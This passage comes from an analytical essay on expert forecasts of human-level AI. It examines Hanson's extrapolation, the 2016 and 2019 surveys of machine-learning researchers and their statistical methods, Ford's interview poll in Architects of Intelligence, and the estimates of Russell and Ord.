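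He also appeals to the "outside view", which means predicting from the record of similar cases instead of the details of the case at hand. People who rely on the details, the "inside view", tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, listed this among nine possible explanations for the gap. Several of the others would weaken Hanson's argument. He had asked only a few people, in conversation, and their answers agreed with his own. Researchers might also have had good reasons to expect faster progress that a question about the past would not capture. Or both questions might be too hard for either set of answers to mean much.

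Grace suggested asking a larger group, and AI Impacts did so in its 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. The 107 usable answers to a version of Hanson's question gave a median date of 2056, more than three centuries earlier than the date from his sample. This almost eliminated the gap between Hanson's question and asking directly, as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the survey's respondents, when asked directly, gave a 50% chance within 45 years.

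Hanson objected that he had asked only people with at least twenty years in their subfield. Experience did make a large difference:

| Time in subfield | Respondents | Median implied date |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 years | 69 | 2044 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 2106 |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 2162 |

Veterans may have a more realistic sense of the difficulty, but the same pattern would appear if progress had sped up and everyone reported it accurately. Suppose a subfield has covered 10% of the distance in twenty years, with six of those ten points in the last five years. A veteran who has seen an average of half a point a year would estimate that 180 years remain. A colleague who arrived five years ago has seen 1.2 points a year and would estimate 75. If the recent pace predicts future progress better, the newcomer's estimate is the better one. Two thirds of the survey's respondents did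 report acceleration, so it probably explains at least part of the difference.

### The assumption of constant speed

Hanson's calculation is based on linear progress, under which a subfield that has covered 5% of the distance would need another 380 years. If progress is exponential instead, and the distance covered doubles every five years, the same subfield would reach 10% in five years, 40% in fifteen and 100% in about twenty-two. Researchers in such a subfield ought to report acceleration, but Grace pointed out that some might regard steady exponential growth as a steady pace and report no change.

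Growth in computing power makes the straight line look especially doubtful. The computing power available to AI researchers grew roughly a thousandfold in the two decades before 2012. If those decades covered 5% of the distance to human-level AI, and the remaining 95% takes nineteen more such periods, then human-level AI needs about 10^57 times as much computing power as researchers had in 2012. That is far more than evolution could have used to produce human intelligence. Progress over the first 5% must therefore have been much slower, relative to the growth in resources, than it will be over the rest.

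Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, made a simpler version of this complaint in *Book Review* (2016). He expected a richer economy, better tools and more research money to speed up progress. Hanson answered in the book that extra funding usually brings a much less than proportionate increase in progress, but Alexander found that the study cited there concerned government spending on crop research. *AGI Timelines* (2016), a blog post written in response, noted that Hanson elsewhere cited a broader study of research spending in 30 countries. Diminishing returns are plausible, but they only mean that doubling resources less than doubles progress, not that the pace will stay constant while resources grow.

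Alexander also thought that Hanson applied different standards to his two timelines. Hanson set aside formal surveys of AI researchers, who generally expected human-level AI in under fifty years, in favour of informal conversations. But for his own date for ems, he relied on a few enthusiastic futurists and, as far as Alexander could tell, asked no neuroscientists. Alexander's criticism seems fair. There is a decent case for asking researchers Hanson's question rather than asking them for a year, but then he should have put it to people who scan and model brains.

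Deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, was already undermining the assumption of constant speed while Hanson was collecting answers. None of the experts he added in 2012 or 2013 reported acceleration. From May 2014 four did, and three of them placed it within the previous two to five years, which fits deep learning's breakthrough in image recognition in 2012. The evidence was mixed, since two others in the same period thought their fields were slowing down. But Hanson said in 2019 that past experience is a guide only while the problems, tools and incentives stay similar, and some of his respondents were describing a change.

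The success of deep learning also cast doubt on his use of the middle subfield. *AGI Timelines* had warned that a few good approaches might make the typical one obsolete, as neural networks were already doing to genetic algorithms, which improve programs by imitating natural selection. This largely happened when large language models took over much of the work in translation, question answering and knowledge representation, so researchers in those fields did not each reach their goals separately. The models can also solve the kind of letter-string puzzles Mitchell had used to study analogy, though these test only a small part of analogical reasoning. Averaging the old subfields gave little warning of this shift because the method that overtook them came from outside most of them.

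### Polls, extrapolation and judgement

Hanson's figure comes from a calculation, but the percentages that go into it are personal judgements, so it is only a little more objective than the Puerto Rico median. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that the optimism of people who enter the field biases forecasts based on personal judgement, but not explicit procedures that others can verify. Others can verify Hanson's division, but not the percentages he used, such as his estimate that knowledge representation had come 10% of the way.

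The calculation did show where he might be wrong. A critic could accept every answer he had collected and still reject the estimate of two to four centuries by denying that the pace would stay constant. The Puerto Rico median came with no reasoning, so a sceptic could question only who had attended. Bostrom's broad distribution was even harder to fault, because almost any arrival date would be compatible with it. It was good advice for a reader in 2017 who wanted to know how uncertain to be, but it was not much help in choosing between 2045 and 2392.

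## The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers

AI Impacts asked researchers Hanson's question as a small part of a much larger survey. Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts ran the survey in May and June 2016 with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans. They mostly asked researchers directly when machines would reach various levels of ability. They published the results in 2017 as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, and a journal version the next year. Toby Ord later used the survey's estimated dates as the starting point for his discussion of AI in *The Precipice*.

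### Who answered

The team emailed 1,634 researchers who had published papers at the 2015 meetings of NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Of these, 352 (21%) replied, about twice as many as had answered Müller and Bostrom's survey. No one was selected for having attended a conference on AGI, so the sample avoided the main complaint about the earlier survey.

The team also tried not to attract people with strong views. Unlike Müller and Bostrom's letter, the 2016 invitation did not mention the survey's content or goals. It offered payment for about twelve minutes' work. A sceptic like Dreyfus could still have quit when he saw the questions, but he would not have known from the invitation that he might object to them.

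To check for bias, the team looked up 399 authors who had not replied. They had more citations on average than the respondents (about 4,500 against 2,700) and had spent longer in the field (11.1 years against 8.6). *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* describes these differences as small, though the citation gap seems larger than that. But neither citations nor seniority predicted when a respondent expected human-level AI, so the absence of these more senior researchers probably had little effect on the survey's dates.

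Seniority didn't matter here, which is odd because it had mattered a great deal for Hanson's question. Hanson should have expected this, given his low opinion of direct questions, but the survey can't show whether he is right about them.

### Every task, better and more cheaply

The survey kept Müller and Bostrom's term, HLMI, but redefined it as the point at which unaided machines could "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were to ignore tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

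The 2016 definition is much harder to meet than the 2013 one, which required machines to do most professions as well as a typical human. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the team changed the definition partly because it feared that people had taken the old one to mean a fairly low level of performance. The change makes it impossible to tell from the two surveys whether expert opinion moved between 2013 and 2016, because we should expect a later date for a harder event even if nobody changed their mind.

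Some respondents instead got a question about the full automation of labour, which they answered after dating the automation of several particular jobs. The team then split each group at random. One half gave the number of years until the event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 and 50 years, except that a typo turned the 50 into 40 for HLMI. AI Impacts lists the median answers:

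| Question | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 15 | 50 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 40 | 90 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 100 | 200 |
| Chance within 10 years | 1% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 10% | 0.01% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (labour) | 30% | 3% |

The two forms gave different results. If the typical researcher thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 40 years, a similar group asked for the chance within 40 years should answer about 50%, but the median answer was 30%. Respondents were assigned a form at random, so the wording probably caused the difference. This is called a framing effect. For almost everything in the survey, people asked for the probability within a fixed number of years were more sceptical than people asked to name the year.

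Nobody knew which form of the question produces better forecasts, so the team gave them equal weight. That was reasonable, but it affects comparisons with older surveys. Müller and Bostrom had asked only for years, as had Walsh, which produces earlier dates. If Müller and Bostrom had split their sample the same way, their range of 2040–50 would probably have been later.

### 2061, or 2138

With both forms combined, respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance within 9 years (by 2025) and a 50% chance within 45 years (by 2061). They gave the full automation of labour a 10% chance within 20 years (by 2036) and a 50% chance within 122 years (by 2138). A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the 77-year gap between the two 50% dates has more to do with the questions than with the technology.

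*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* checks its result against Walsh's survey. It compares 2057, the median answer from the half of its respondents who named a year, with 2061 for Walsh's AI experts and 2065 for his roboticists. It calls his question "almost identical" and concludes that the result holds for experts outside machine learning.

The two surveys asked about different events, because Walsh had kept Müller and Bostrom's easier definition. The machine-learning researchers therefore gave a slightly earlier date for a much harder event. They may have been more optimistic than Walsh's experts, or people in both surveys may have paid little attention to the definition and dated some general idea of human-level AI. In either case, the close agreement between the surveys gives little reason to trust the dates.

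### Asia and North America

The largest disagreement was between regions. Respondents whose first degree was from Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, while for those with a first degree from North America the figure was 74 years. The gap was wider between the two countries with the most respondents, China (28 years) and the United States (76 years). Many of the Asian graduates had since moved abroad. The regional gap remained after the team accounted for gender, citations, seniority and the form of the question.

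General optimism about automation doesn't explain the Asian graduates' forecasts very well, because their answers on particular jobs were closer to the North Americans'. They expected machines to be able to drive trucks in 10.2 years, while the North Americans said 10.6. The gap was about ten years for surgeons, and it reached several decades only for HLMI and the full automation of labour, the two most remote and abstract events in the survey. The two groups seem to have had a similar view of where the technology stood but to have extrapolated from it differently.

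The gap, which the survey team did not explain, makes the date of 2061 hard to interpret. About 30% of respondents had studied in Asia and 25% in North America. A conference with a different mix of nationalities could have produced a date many years earlier or later, even with no new evidence about AI. Respondents didn't realize how far apart they were. AI Impacts reports that more than half guessed they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist.

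### From three answers to one curve

No respondent was asked about 2061. The date comes from a calculation with three steps.

First, each person's answers become three points on a graph of probability against time, for example 10% at 15 years, 50% at 40 years and 90% at 100 years.

Second, a computer draws a smooth curve near the three points. The team used the gamma distribution, whose cumulative curve F(t) starts at zero on the day of the survey and climbs towards 100%. Two numbers control it, a shape k and a scale θ. The computer picks the k and θ that make the following sum as small as possible, where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the person's three probabilities and t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the matching times:

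(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

Third, the team averaged the curves by taking, for each future year, the mean probability that HLMI would exist by then. This average reached 10% in 2025 and 50% in 2061.

Averaging has a large effect on the early dates. If three researchers gave HLMI a 28%, 2% and 0% chance by 2025, the mean would be 10%, even though two of the three thought it next to impossible, and the median would be 2%. If they said 95%, 45% and 10% for 2061, the mean would be 50% and the median 45%, a difference too small to matter.

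The real answers showed a very similar effect. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) reprocessed the 2016 data in *Forecasting AI Progress*, using the median shape and median scale of all the fitted curves, a method less sensitive to outliers. The 50% date moved only from 2061 to 2058, but the 10% date moved from 2025 to 2032, and the chance of HLMI by 2025 fell from 10% to 2%. The raw answers also support a lower early probability. Among respondents asked for the chance of HLMI within ten years, the median answer was 1%.

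So the 50% date is fairly robust, while "10% by 2025" depends on a minority who expected HLMI very soon. Using the mean is reasonable, because a few researchers may have seen something the others missed, and a pooled forecast ought to give them some weight. But the mean does not describe what the typical researcher believed.

The gamma curve also always reaches 100% eventually, so it represents a respondent's doubt that HLMI is possible as a very late arrival. This has little effect on the 50% date, but it is a reason to distrust the far end of the curve.

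### How much the choices matter

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) tested these choices one at a time on answers from the 2023 round of the survey.

Adamczewski began with the gamma curve, which has only two parameters and so usually can't pass through all three of a respondent's points. Some of the fits were very poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. He replaced the gamma with a flexible curve that matches every answer exactly. This is clearly better in principle, but it barely changed the combined result, perhaps because most of the original fits were acceptable.

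Replacing the mean with the median had a larger effect. It lowered the probabilities for early years, raised them for late ones, and left the 50% date roughly unchanged. Adamczewski preferred the median but had "very low" confidence that it was an improvement.

Both choices mattered less than the choice of question. By the original method, the 50% date in 2023 was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. He regarded these as two wordings of one question, pooled the answers with equal weight, and got 2073. The pooled date may not mean much, since it falls between two groups of answers that are decades apart, but he had a good reason for pooling them. He looked at twenty papers that cited the survey and found seven that reported at least one of the dates. Six gave only the earlier date, for tasks, and one gave both.

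He advised against quoting a single year and suggested saying instead that the experts thought full automation unlikely by 2048 (20%) and likely by 2103 (80%). This would have been good advice in 2017 too, because a reader who hears only "2061" doesn't learn how unsure the researchers were and will probably never hear about the 2138 figure.

### The same question in 2019

In autumn 2019, a team that again included Zhang and Dafoe surveyed authors from the 2018 meetings of the same two conferences. They contacted 2,652 people and received 524 responses, of which 296 contained usable forecasts. The team also went back to the 352 people who had answered in 2016. They could match 49 of them to their earlier answers on HLMI, which let them see whether individual researchers had changed their minds.

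The new respondents estimated a date for a somewhat easier milestone. Machines had to do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, but did not have to do them more cheaply. The 49 earlier respondents got the 2016 definition again. All the dates below use the median method, so they can be compared with each other but not with the original dates of 2025 and 2061.

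| Respondents | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, everyone | 2032 | 2058 | 2106 |
| 2019, new respondents | 2034 | 2060 | 2107 |
| The matched 49, in 2016 | 2037 | 2062 | 2105 |
| The matched 49, in 2019 | 2042 | 2076 | 2134 |

The 50% date was 42 years away in 2016 and 41 years away in 2019, so the 2019 estimate was about two years later. The easier definition used in 2019 should have brought the date forward, if respondents took notice of it. Unlike the 2016 respondents, they were not told to assume that science would continue undisturbed, which may have pushed the date back a little.

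The matched group's forecast moved fourteen years later, but this is weak evidence that opinion had changed. With only 49 people, a difference of that size would arise by chance about one time in ten. The shift also came entirely from one form of the question. Among the 22 people who gave probabilities for fixed years, the median chance of HLMI within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%. Among the 27 who named a year, the median moved slightly earlier, from 2063 (47 years after 2016) to 2059 (40 years after 2019). The follow-up does show that expert timelines were not getting shorter in 2019, the year before OpenAI released its large language model GPT-3.

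Yet the researchers had noticed that AI was improving. The 2019 survey repeated 18 questions about narrower achievements, and the forecasts for 13 of them moved earlier. The date by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034, and the date for matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a hard mathematics contest for undergraduates, moved 29 years earlier. These dates moved earlier even though the 2019 questions were stricter, requiring that someone had achieved the result and made it public, while the 2016 questions required only that a leading laboratory could achieve it. The evidence is a little shaky, because the overall change was statistically significant in some tests but not in others.

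Researchers brought forward their dates for writing and mathematics by decades but left the date for HLMI where it was. Zhang and colleagues also found no correlation across respondents between dates for these achievements and dates for HLMI. It's therefore doubtful that many respondents based their HLMI date on their near-term forecasts. A researcher could still defend leaving the HLMI date unchanged by arguing that novels and contest problems are a small part of "every task", and that the date depends on robotics or some unknown obstacle.

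### What the books made of it

Most of the books came too early to use the survey or had figures of their own. Bostrom, Armstrong, Shanahan and Hanson had all published by 2016, Tegmark used the poll from Puerto Rico, and Ford asked his interviewees for their own estimates. The older dates also remained in use. In 2019, Mind Matters, a news site about natural and artificial intelligence, compared Ford's results with "larger surveys" that suggested 2040–2050. That is Müller and Bostrom's range. The 2016 survey was larger than theirs and gave a later date.

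Ord used the survey directly in *The Precipice*. The LessWrong post *The best way so far to explain AI risk* reprints the relevant pages. Ord quoted the definition of HLMI correctly and gave both dates, 50% by 2061 and 10% by 2025. He warned that these were "a measure of what experts find plausible" more than of when AGI will arrive, and that there was a lot of disagreement. His account is careful, except that it calls the respondents "top researchers". Anyone with a paper at either conference could take part, and the median respondent had a career of six years.

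Ord's conclusions from the dates are less secure. He wrote that experts on average saw AGI as "plausible within a decade" and more likely than not within a century. The first claim rests on the 10% figure for 2025, which becomes 2% using the median curve. The second is true for the question about tasks but not for the one about occupations, where the 50% date was 122 years away. Ord does not mention that date alongside the other two. Adamczewski later found the same selective reporting in academic papers.

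*Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (Nautilus, 2020), an excerpt from the book, kept the 2061 date but cut the weaker 2025 date and the warning about how to interpret the figures. Readers therefore saw 2061 without being told, at that point, how little the researchers agreed on it.

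## The researchers' guesses in Architects of Intelligence (2018)

The surveys reached hundreds of researchers by email, usually with questions that took a few minutes to answer. For *Architects of Intelligence*, Ford (2018) instead interviewed 23 well-known people in AI between February and August 2018, nearly all of them for at least an hour. Ford is a futurist who had founded a software company, and his previous book, *Rise of the Robots*, warned that automation could put large numbers of people out of work. His publisher transcribed and edited the interviews, and each interviewee could then revise and expand the text, so their comments on timing in the book were more than offhand remarks.

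Ford picked the 23 interviewees himself and admitted that any such list is subjective. He included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the three best-known pioneers of deep learning, along with leaders of industrial laboratories, several roboticists, and some researchers who thought the field relied too heavily on neural networks. A few, such as Bostrom and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson, whose company develops devices that connect to the brain, were not AI researchers in the usual sense. Nineteen of the 23 worked in the United States.

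Ford asked everyone he interviewed about the path to AGI, and then asked them to guess the year by which human-level AI would have a 50% chance of existing. At the end of the book, he describes the question slightly differently, as asking when there would be at least a 50% probability that AGI had been achieved. He calls the poll "very informal".

### Eighteen guesses

Five people refused to name a year. The other 18 gave these:

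| Year | Years from 2018 | Guesses | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| 2036 | 18 | 1 | 2 |
| 2038 | 20 | 1 | 3 |
| 2040 | 22 | 1 | 4 |
| 2068 | 50 | 3 | 7 |
| 2080 | 62 | 1 | 8 |
| 2088 | 70 | 1 | 9 |
| 2098 | 80 | 2 | 11 |
| 2118 | 100 | 3 | 14 |
| 2168 | 150 | 2 | 16 |
| 2188 | 170 | 1 | 17 |
| 2200 | 182 | 1 | 18 |

The 18 guesses total 1,465 years from 2018, an average of a little over 81, which gives the mean of 2099 that Ford printed. He didn't print the median, which is 2093, halfway between the ninth and tenth guesses of 2088 and 2098.

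One guess falls before 2030, three before 2040 and 11 before 2100. *When Will Science Achieve AI* (2019), an article in the magazine Luckbox, reported that "a number of participants" thought AGI might arrive within twenty years, and going by the guesses, three did.

Only Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks let Ford print their names with their guesses, which were the two most extreme. Kurzweil gave 2029, the date he had defended for almost two decades. Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, gave 2200. Both had already contributed to a 2017 IEEE Spectrum feature, *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away*. Excluding their two answers lowers the mean by less than two years and leaves the median at 2093, so Brooks's guess doesn't explain the late average.

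The five who refused to guess matter more, because their answers could put the median for all 23 anywhere from 2068, if they all expected AGI earlier than everyone else, to 2118, if they all expected it later. To explain why people were so reluctant to put their names to a date, Ford told The Verge (2018) that those with shorter time frames were probably worried about being held to them. This is plausible, since a researcher who guesses 2036 may still be working then and have to explain a wrong guess, while one who guesses 2168 will not. If the same worry kept some of the five from answering, the published guesses are later than what the group as a whole expected.

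### One date per person

Each guess is one person's median, so the list shows how much the interviewees disagreed but very little about how unsure each of them was. A person who answered 2068 might have given AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2040, or a 2% chance. Seven people thought AGI probably wouldn't arrive by 2100. The list doesn't show how many of the 18 saw a 10% chance of AGI by 2030, which could be anywhere from Kurzweil alone to all of them.

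If AGI arrived in 2035, that would count against a researcher who had answered 2118, but how much would depend on the probability the researcher had given to AGI arriving by 2035, which Ford didn't ask for.

The average of the researchers' 50% dates is not the same as the date by which the group as a whole gives AGI a 50% chance. The Verge conflated the two when it reported that the researchers saw a 50% chance of AGI being built by 2099. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance by 2029 and a 95% chance by 2060, while another gives it a 10% chance by 2060 and a 50% chance by 2200. Their 50% dates average about 2115. But their probabilities for 2060 average 52.5%, so a forecast that averaged the two would reach 50% before 2060, more than half a century before the average of their dates.

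*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* could pool its respondents' views in this way because it had three points for each person and could fit a curve to them. Ford had only one point per person, so his 2099 and the survey's 2061 were calculated differently. Ford's median of 2093 is a better starting point for comparing the two groups.

### Who would name a date

The interviews show some of the uncertainty that the list leaves out. Bengio refused to give a date, telling Ford, "It's useless to guess a date because we have no clue," though he was willing to say that AGI wouldn't arrive in the next few years. He explained the uncertainty with an image borrowed from LeCun, in which researchers climbing a hill near the top and see more hills behind it, with no way of knowing how many there are.

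LeCun used the same image but was more willing to give numbers. His first mountain was getting machines to learn how the world works by watching it, as babies do. He thought it would probably take ten years to find a way to do this and for it to have any effect in the real world. He said nobody could count the mountains beyond that one, so AGI "might take 50 years, it might take 100 years".

Hinton needed the most persuading to give an estimate, because he doubted that anyone would build a single general-purpose machine like Commander Data, the android in *Star Trek*. He expected neural networks to become much better than people at some things while remaining much worse at others. Ford asked when machines might match human reasoning, then when one might be as intelligent as a person overall, and both times Hinton said only that general reasoning would take quite a long time. Ford then described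 a two-hour Turing test. Hinton saw a reasonable probability that a machine would pass it somewhere between 10 and 100 years away, and a very small probability that one would pass before the end of the next decade. He added that there was a big probability that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered virus, would wipe out humanity within the century.

Hinton's range is about half as wide as the spread of the whole poll, which ran from 11 to 182 years. If other interviewees were as unsure as he was, two people who gave Ford guesses fifty years apart may hardly have disagreed. Hinton also gave numbers only once he had a specific test to put a date on. Bostrom considered a long and difficult Turing test, with experts asking the questions, a fair rough criterion for full success, but LeCun thought the test was too easy to trick. A date for passing it therefore wouldn't have meant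 the same thing to all three.

Stuart Russell answered with a story. On 11 September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms. Leo Szilard read about the speech the next morning, was annoyed by it, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell concluded that quantitative predictions about breakthroughs are futile, and that "never" can turn out to mean 16 hours. But the story covers only the idea, and physicists did not get a chain reaction going until December 1942. On that precedent, even if someone had thought of the last missing idea the day after Russell's interview, AGI could still have been years away.

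When Ford pressed him, Russell said he expected AGI within his children's lifetime, and joked that medicine might lengthen their lives quite a bit. He thought it was probably not hundreds of years away. He argued that researchers understood the missing breakthroughs well enough to describe them, that the field had made a dozen or so of similar size in sixty years, and that more clever people were working on AI than ever before. Someone who shares these premises but thinks researchers have described only some of the missing breakthroughs could reasonably give a much later date.

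Andrew Ng, who had led AI groups at Google and the Chinese search company Baidu, said he didn't know whether AGI would come in his lifetime, but thought there was a good chance it wouldn't. He complained that the public mistook rapid progress on specialized tasks for progress towards general intelligence, where he saw very little.

Demis Hassabis founded DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent, to build AGI. In his interview with Ford, he talked about milestones but gave no year. He said that DeepMind had passed several milestones since 2010 but was "a long way" from the ones that remained.

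Bostrom gave no year in that part of his interview either, but he said progress since *Superintelligence* had been faster than he expected. Ford reminded him that the book had put a computer Go champion about a decade away, when it took two years. Bostrom replied that he had only said what would happen if progress continued at its recent pace, and that DeepMind had then put talented people and a lot of computing power into the problem. That is a fair reading of what he wrote. Hanson's extrapolation has the same weakness on a larger scale, since progress could speed up if people put more effort into the problem.

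### The missing breakthroughs

The interviewees agreed more about which abilities machines lacked than about how long it would take to develop them. Bengio, LeCun, Ng and Bostrom all told Ford that machines needed to learn from unlabelled data. Most successful systems at the time relied on supervised learning, in which people supply the right answer for each example. Ng pointed out that no parent shows a child thousands of coffee mugs. Bengio and Bostrom also wanted machines to understand cause and effect. Hassabis wanted them to form abstract concepts and apply what they learned in one area to another.

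Hinton agreed that learning without labels was one of the main obstacles, but he suggested training machines to predict the next word in a text, so that the text itself supplies the labels. OpenAI released its first GPT model, which learned this way, in June 2018, while Ford was still conducting his interviews. Later models built on the same method got much further than most of the interviewees seem to have expected. Predicting text was only part of what LeCun had asked for, because he also wanted machines to learn from video and thought that much of intelligence had nothing to do with language.

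Russell named two gaps. The first was understanding language well enough to read a chemistry textbook and then solve real exam problems, showing the derivations. The second was planning over long periods. He pointed out that typing a paragraph takes tens of millions of signals to the muscles, while DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero could look only 20 or 30 steps ahead. People manage because they plan in large steps, such as "write another chapter this afternoon", and fill in the details later. Researchers didn't know how to get machines to invent such steps.

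He told Ford that these breakthroughs had "nothing to do with bigger datasets or faster machines", so there was no trend to extrapolate. This was the strongest reason anyone in the book gave for refusing to forecast, but it proved mostly wrong for the chemistry textbook. Large language models have since learned to solve such problems, and bigger datasets and faster machines contributed a lot to that.

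The sharpest disagreement was over how much structure people have to build into AI systems. Gary Marcus was the best-known critic of relying on deep learning alone. On the day he debated Marcus, LeCun told Ford that Marcus's view was not very well accepted in the field. But LeCun also said that everyone, himself included, agreed that some structure was needed, and that they differed over how much and what kind. Marcus's side thought that machines would need explicit ways to handle logic and symbols. Hinton compared hybrids of deep learning and symbolic methods to a car maker who admits that electric motors are good but uses one to inject petrol into the engine.

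Ford told The Verge that researchers with a background in deep learning tended to expect future progress to come from neural networks, while others wanted to add methods such as symbolic logic. One would expect those who thought neural networks were nearly enough to give earlier dates, but readers can't check this because the guesses are anonymous.

### Why so late?

Ford called his average "quite pessimistic" compared with other surveys, most of which he said had produced dates between 2040 and 2050. He suggested that some of those surveys had included people from outside AI research. He described his own group as small but "very elite", and concluded that it put AGI at least 50 years away, and possibly 100 or more.

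Some of the gap comes from the comparison Ford chose. He took the other dates from AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys*. According to that page, several of the groups surveyed probably contained too many optimists. The range of 2040 to 2050 fits Müller and Bostrom and the polls at AGI conferences, but the larger 2016 survey gave 2061, and Walsh's experts gave 2061 and 2065. A 2018 survey by Ross Gruetzemacher, which AI Impacts lists, gave 2074. In a 2005 poll that nearly matched Ford's, 26 people in technology gave a median of 2085.

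He also compared a mean with medians. Among the 29 most-cited researchers who answered Müller and Bostrom, the median 50% date was 2050 and the mean was 2072. The median for Ford's group is 43 years later, and the mean is 27 years later. The median is the better guide here, as it was for the earlier survey. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) lists a standard deviation of 110 years for the 29 researchers' 50% dates, about twice the figure for Ford's 18. A gap of roughly 20 to 40 years therefore remains, depending on the survey.

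Luck alone is unlikely to explain why only four of the 18 researchers who gave Ford a year chose 2057 or earlier. In the 2016 survey, 2057 was the median among respondents asked to name a year. If half of all leading researchers would have answered 2057 or earlier, a random draw of 18 would contain about nine such answers on average, and the chance of four or fewer would be about 1.5%. A cutoff of 2050 gives the same result, because nobody gave Ford a year between 2040 and 2068. However, the five researchers who refused to give a year weaken this conclusion. If all five privately expected AGI before 2050, nine of the 23 would have had early dates, and a result that low would occur by chance about one time in five. Ford also didn't choose his interviewees at random.

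Rounding explains even less. Thirteen of the 18 guesses are a multiple of ten years after 2018, and eight of those are a multiple of fifty. Most people seem to have given a round number, such as "a hundred years", which became 2118 in the table, so the individual dates are very rough. But even if all eight people who gave a multiple of fifty had rounded up by 25 years, the mean would fall only to 2088 and the median to about 2090.

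The wording of the question might have mattered more. Ford left "human-level AI" largely undefined, so some interviewees may have imagined a complete artificial mind, which is much more than a machine that can do most jobs. This could explain some of the difference from Müller and Bostrom's dates. It is a poor explanation for the difference from the 2016 survey, which used a very demanding definition of HLMI and still produced an earlier date.

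Unlike Müller and Bostrom, Ford also didn't ask people to assume that science would continue without a major disruption. Allowing for disruption could delay the 50% date by many years for someone with Hinton's fears about war and disease. And because Ford asked for a single date, without 10% or 90% dates, some people may have given their expected date, which would usually be later than their median.

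The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Before the conversation turned to timing, Ford asked Bengio, LeCun, Russell and Ng what breakthroughs were missing, so they had just been listing obstacles. Walsh's experts also considered particular jobs before giving their late dates, as did the respondents who gave the 2016 survey's date of 2138 for the full automation of labour. Ford's median falls between that date and the survey's 2061 for HLMI. Hanson would say that the interviewees gave better answers because they had the real difficulties in mind. They may equally have given too much weight to the obstacles they had just described and too little to solutions nobody had thought of yet.

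Ford suspected that age influenced the guesses. He told The Verge that the younger researchers were probably more optimistic, and that several of his interviewees were in their seventies and had lived through the field's ups and downs. He didn't publish ages with the guesses, so nobody else can test this. Kurzweil, who turned 70 that year, gave the earliest date, though one exception doesn't refute a rough tendency. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* found no link between seniority and HLMI dates, which counts against Ford's idea, but most of its respondents were too new to the field to show much about people who had been in it for forty years.

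Eminence doesn't explain the gap either, since the most-cited researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey were just as distinguished and gave a median of 2050. Etzioni's poll of AAAI fellows, which AI Impacts summarizes, can't show which of the other two is the outlier. It looks closer to Ford's, because 92.5% of the fellows thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away or would never come, and 14 of the 18 people in Ford's poll (78%) put the 50% date for AGI more than 25 years away. But the most-cited group's median was also that far off.

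The interviewees' origins may have mattered more to their guesses than their fame. In the 2016 survey, people with a first degree from North America put the 50% date for HLMI 74 years away, decades later than people with a first degree from Asia did. The median guess in Ford's poll was 75 years away. The great majority of his interviewees worked in the United States, and the only East Asian country among the origins he lists is China. Fei-Fei Li, who was born there, took her first degree at Princeton. The two figures are close partly by coincidence, since several of the others, including Hinton and Hassabis, had studied in Britain. Still, the match suggests that Ford's dates look strange mainly when compared with surveys of a different mix of people.

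Of these explanations, only geography and question order are associated with differences of several decades in other surveys, and the poll can't separate their effects. A repeat poll could do so fairly easily by asking half of the interviewees for a date before anyone mentions an obstacle.

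## Estimates in the books of 2019–2020

Stuart Russell told Ford in 2018 that he expected AGI within his children's lifetime, repeating an answer that had already embarrassed him once. He told that story in *Human Compatible* (2019) and put a number on the estimate. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord gave a probability for the coming century instead of a date. The best-known sceptical books of those years mostly contained neither dates nor probabilities, though their authors plainly thought AGI was a long way off.

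### Russell at Davos

In January 2015, Russell spoke at a session of the World Economic Forum in Davos that he understood to be off the record. Someone asked when superintelligent AI would arrive, and he answered that it would probably be in his children's lifetime. He writes in *Human Compatible* that within about two hours *The Daily Telegraph* had published his remarks, with pictures of Terminator robots and a headline about how "sociopathic" robots could overrun the human race within a generation.

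A generation is usually 25 or 30 years, which would mean 2040 to 2045. A child who was ten in 2015 could easily live into the 2090s, so the headline cut Russell's timeline by more than half. It also presented his forecast of the technology's arrival as a forecast of an attack.

Other coverage made the date vaguer and nearer. According to Youth Time's *Will machines overtake humans*, Russell predicted at Davos that robots would overtake humans "during the near future". In the same article, Alison Gopnik, a psychologist who studies how children learn, replied that computers might become smart one day but were not yet even as smart as a two-year-old. Youth Time presents hers as the more cheerful view, but both could be right, since she was describing AI in 2015 and he was talking about AI several decades later.

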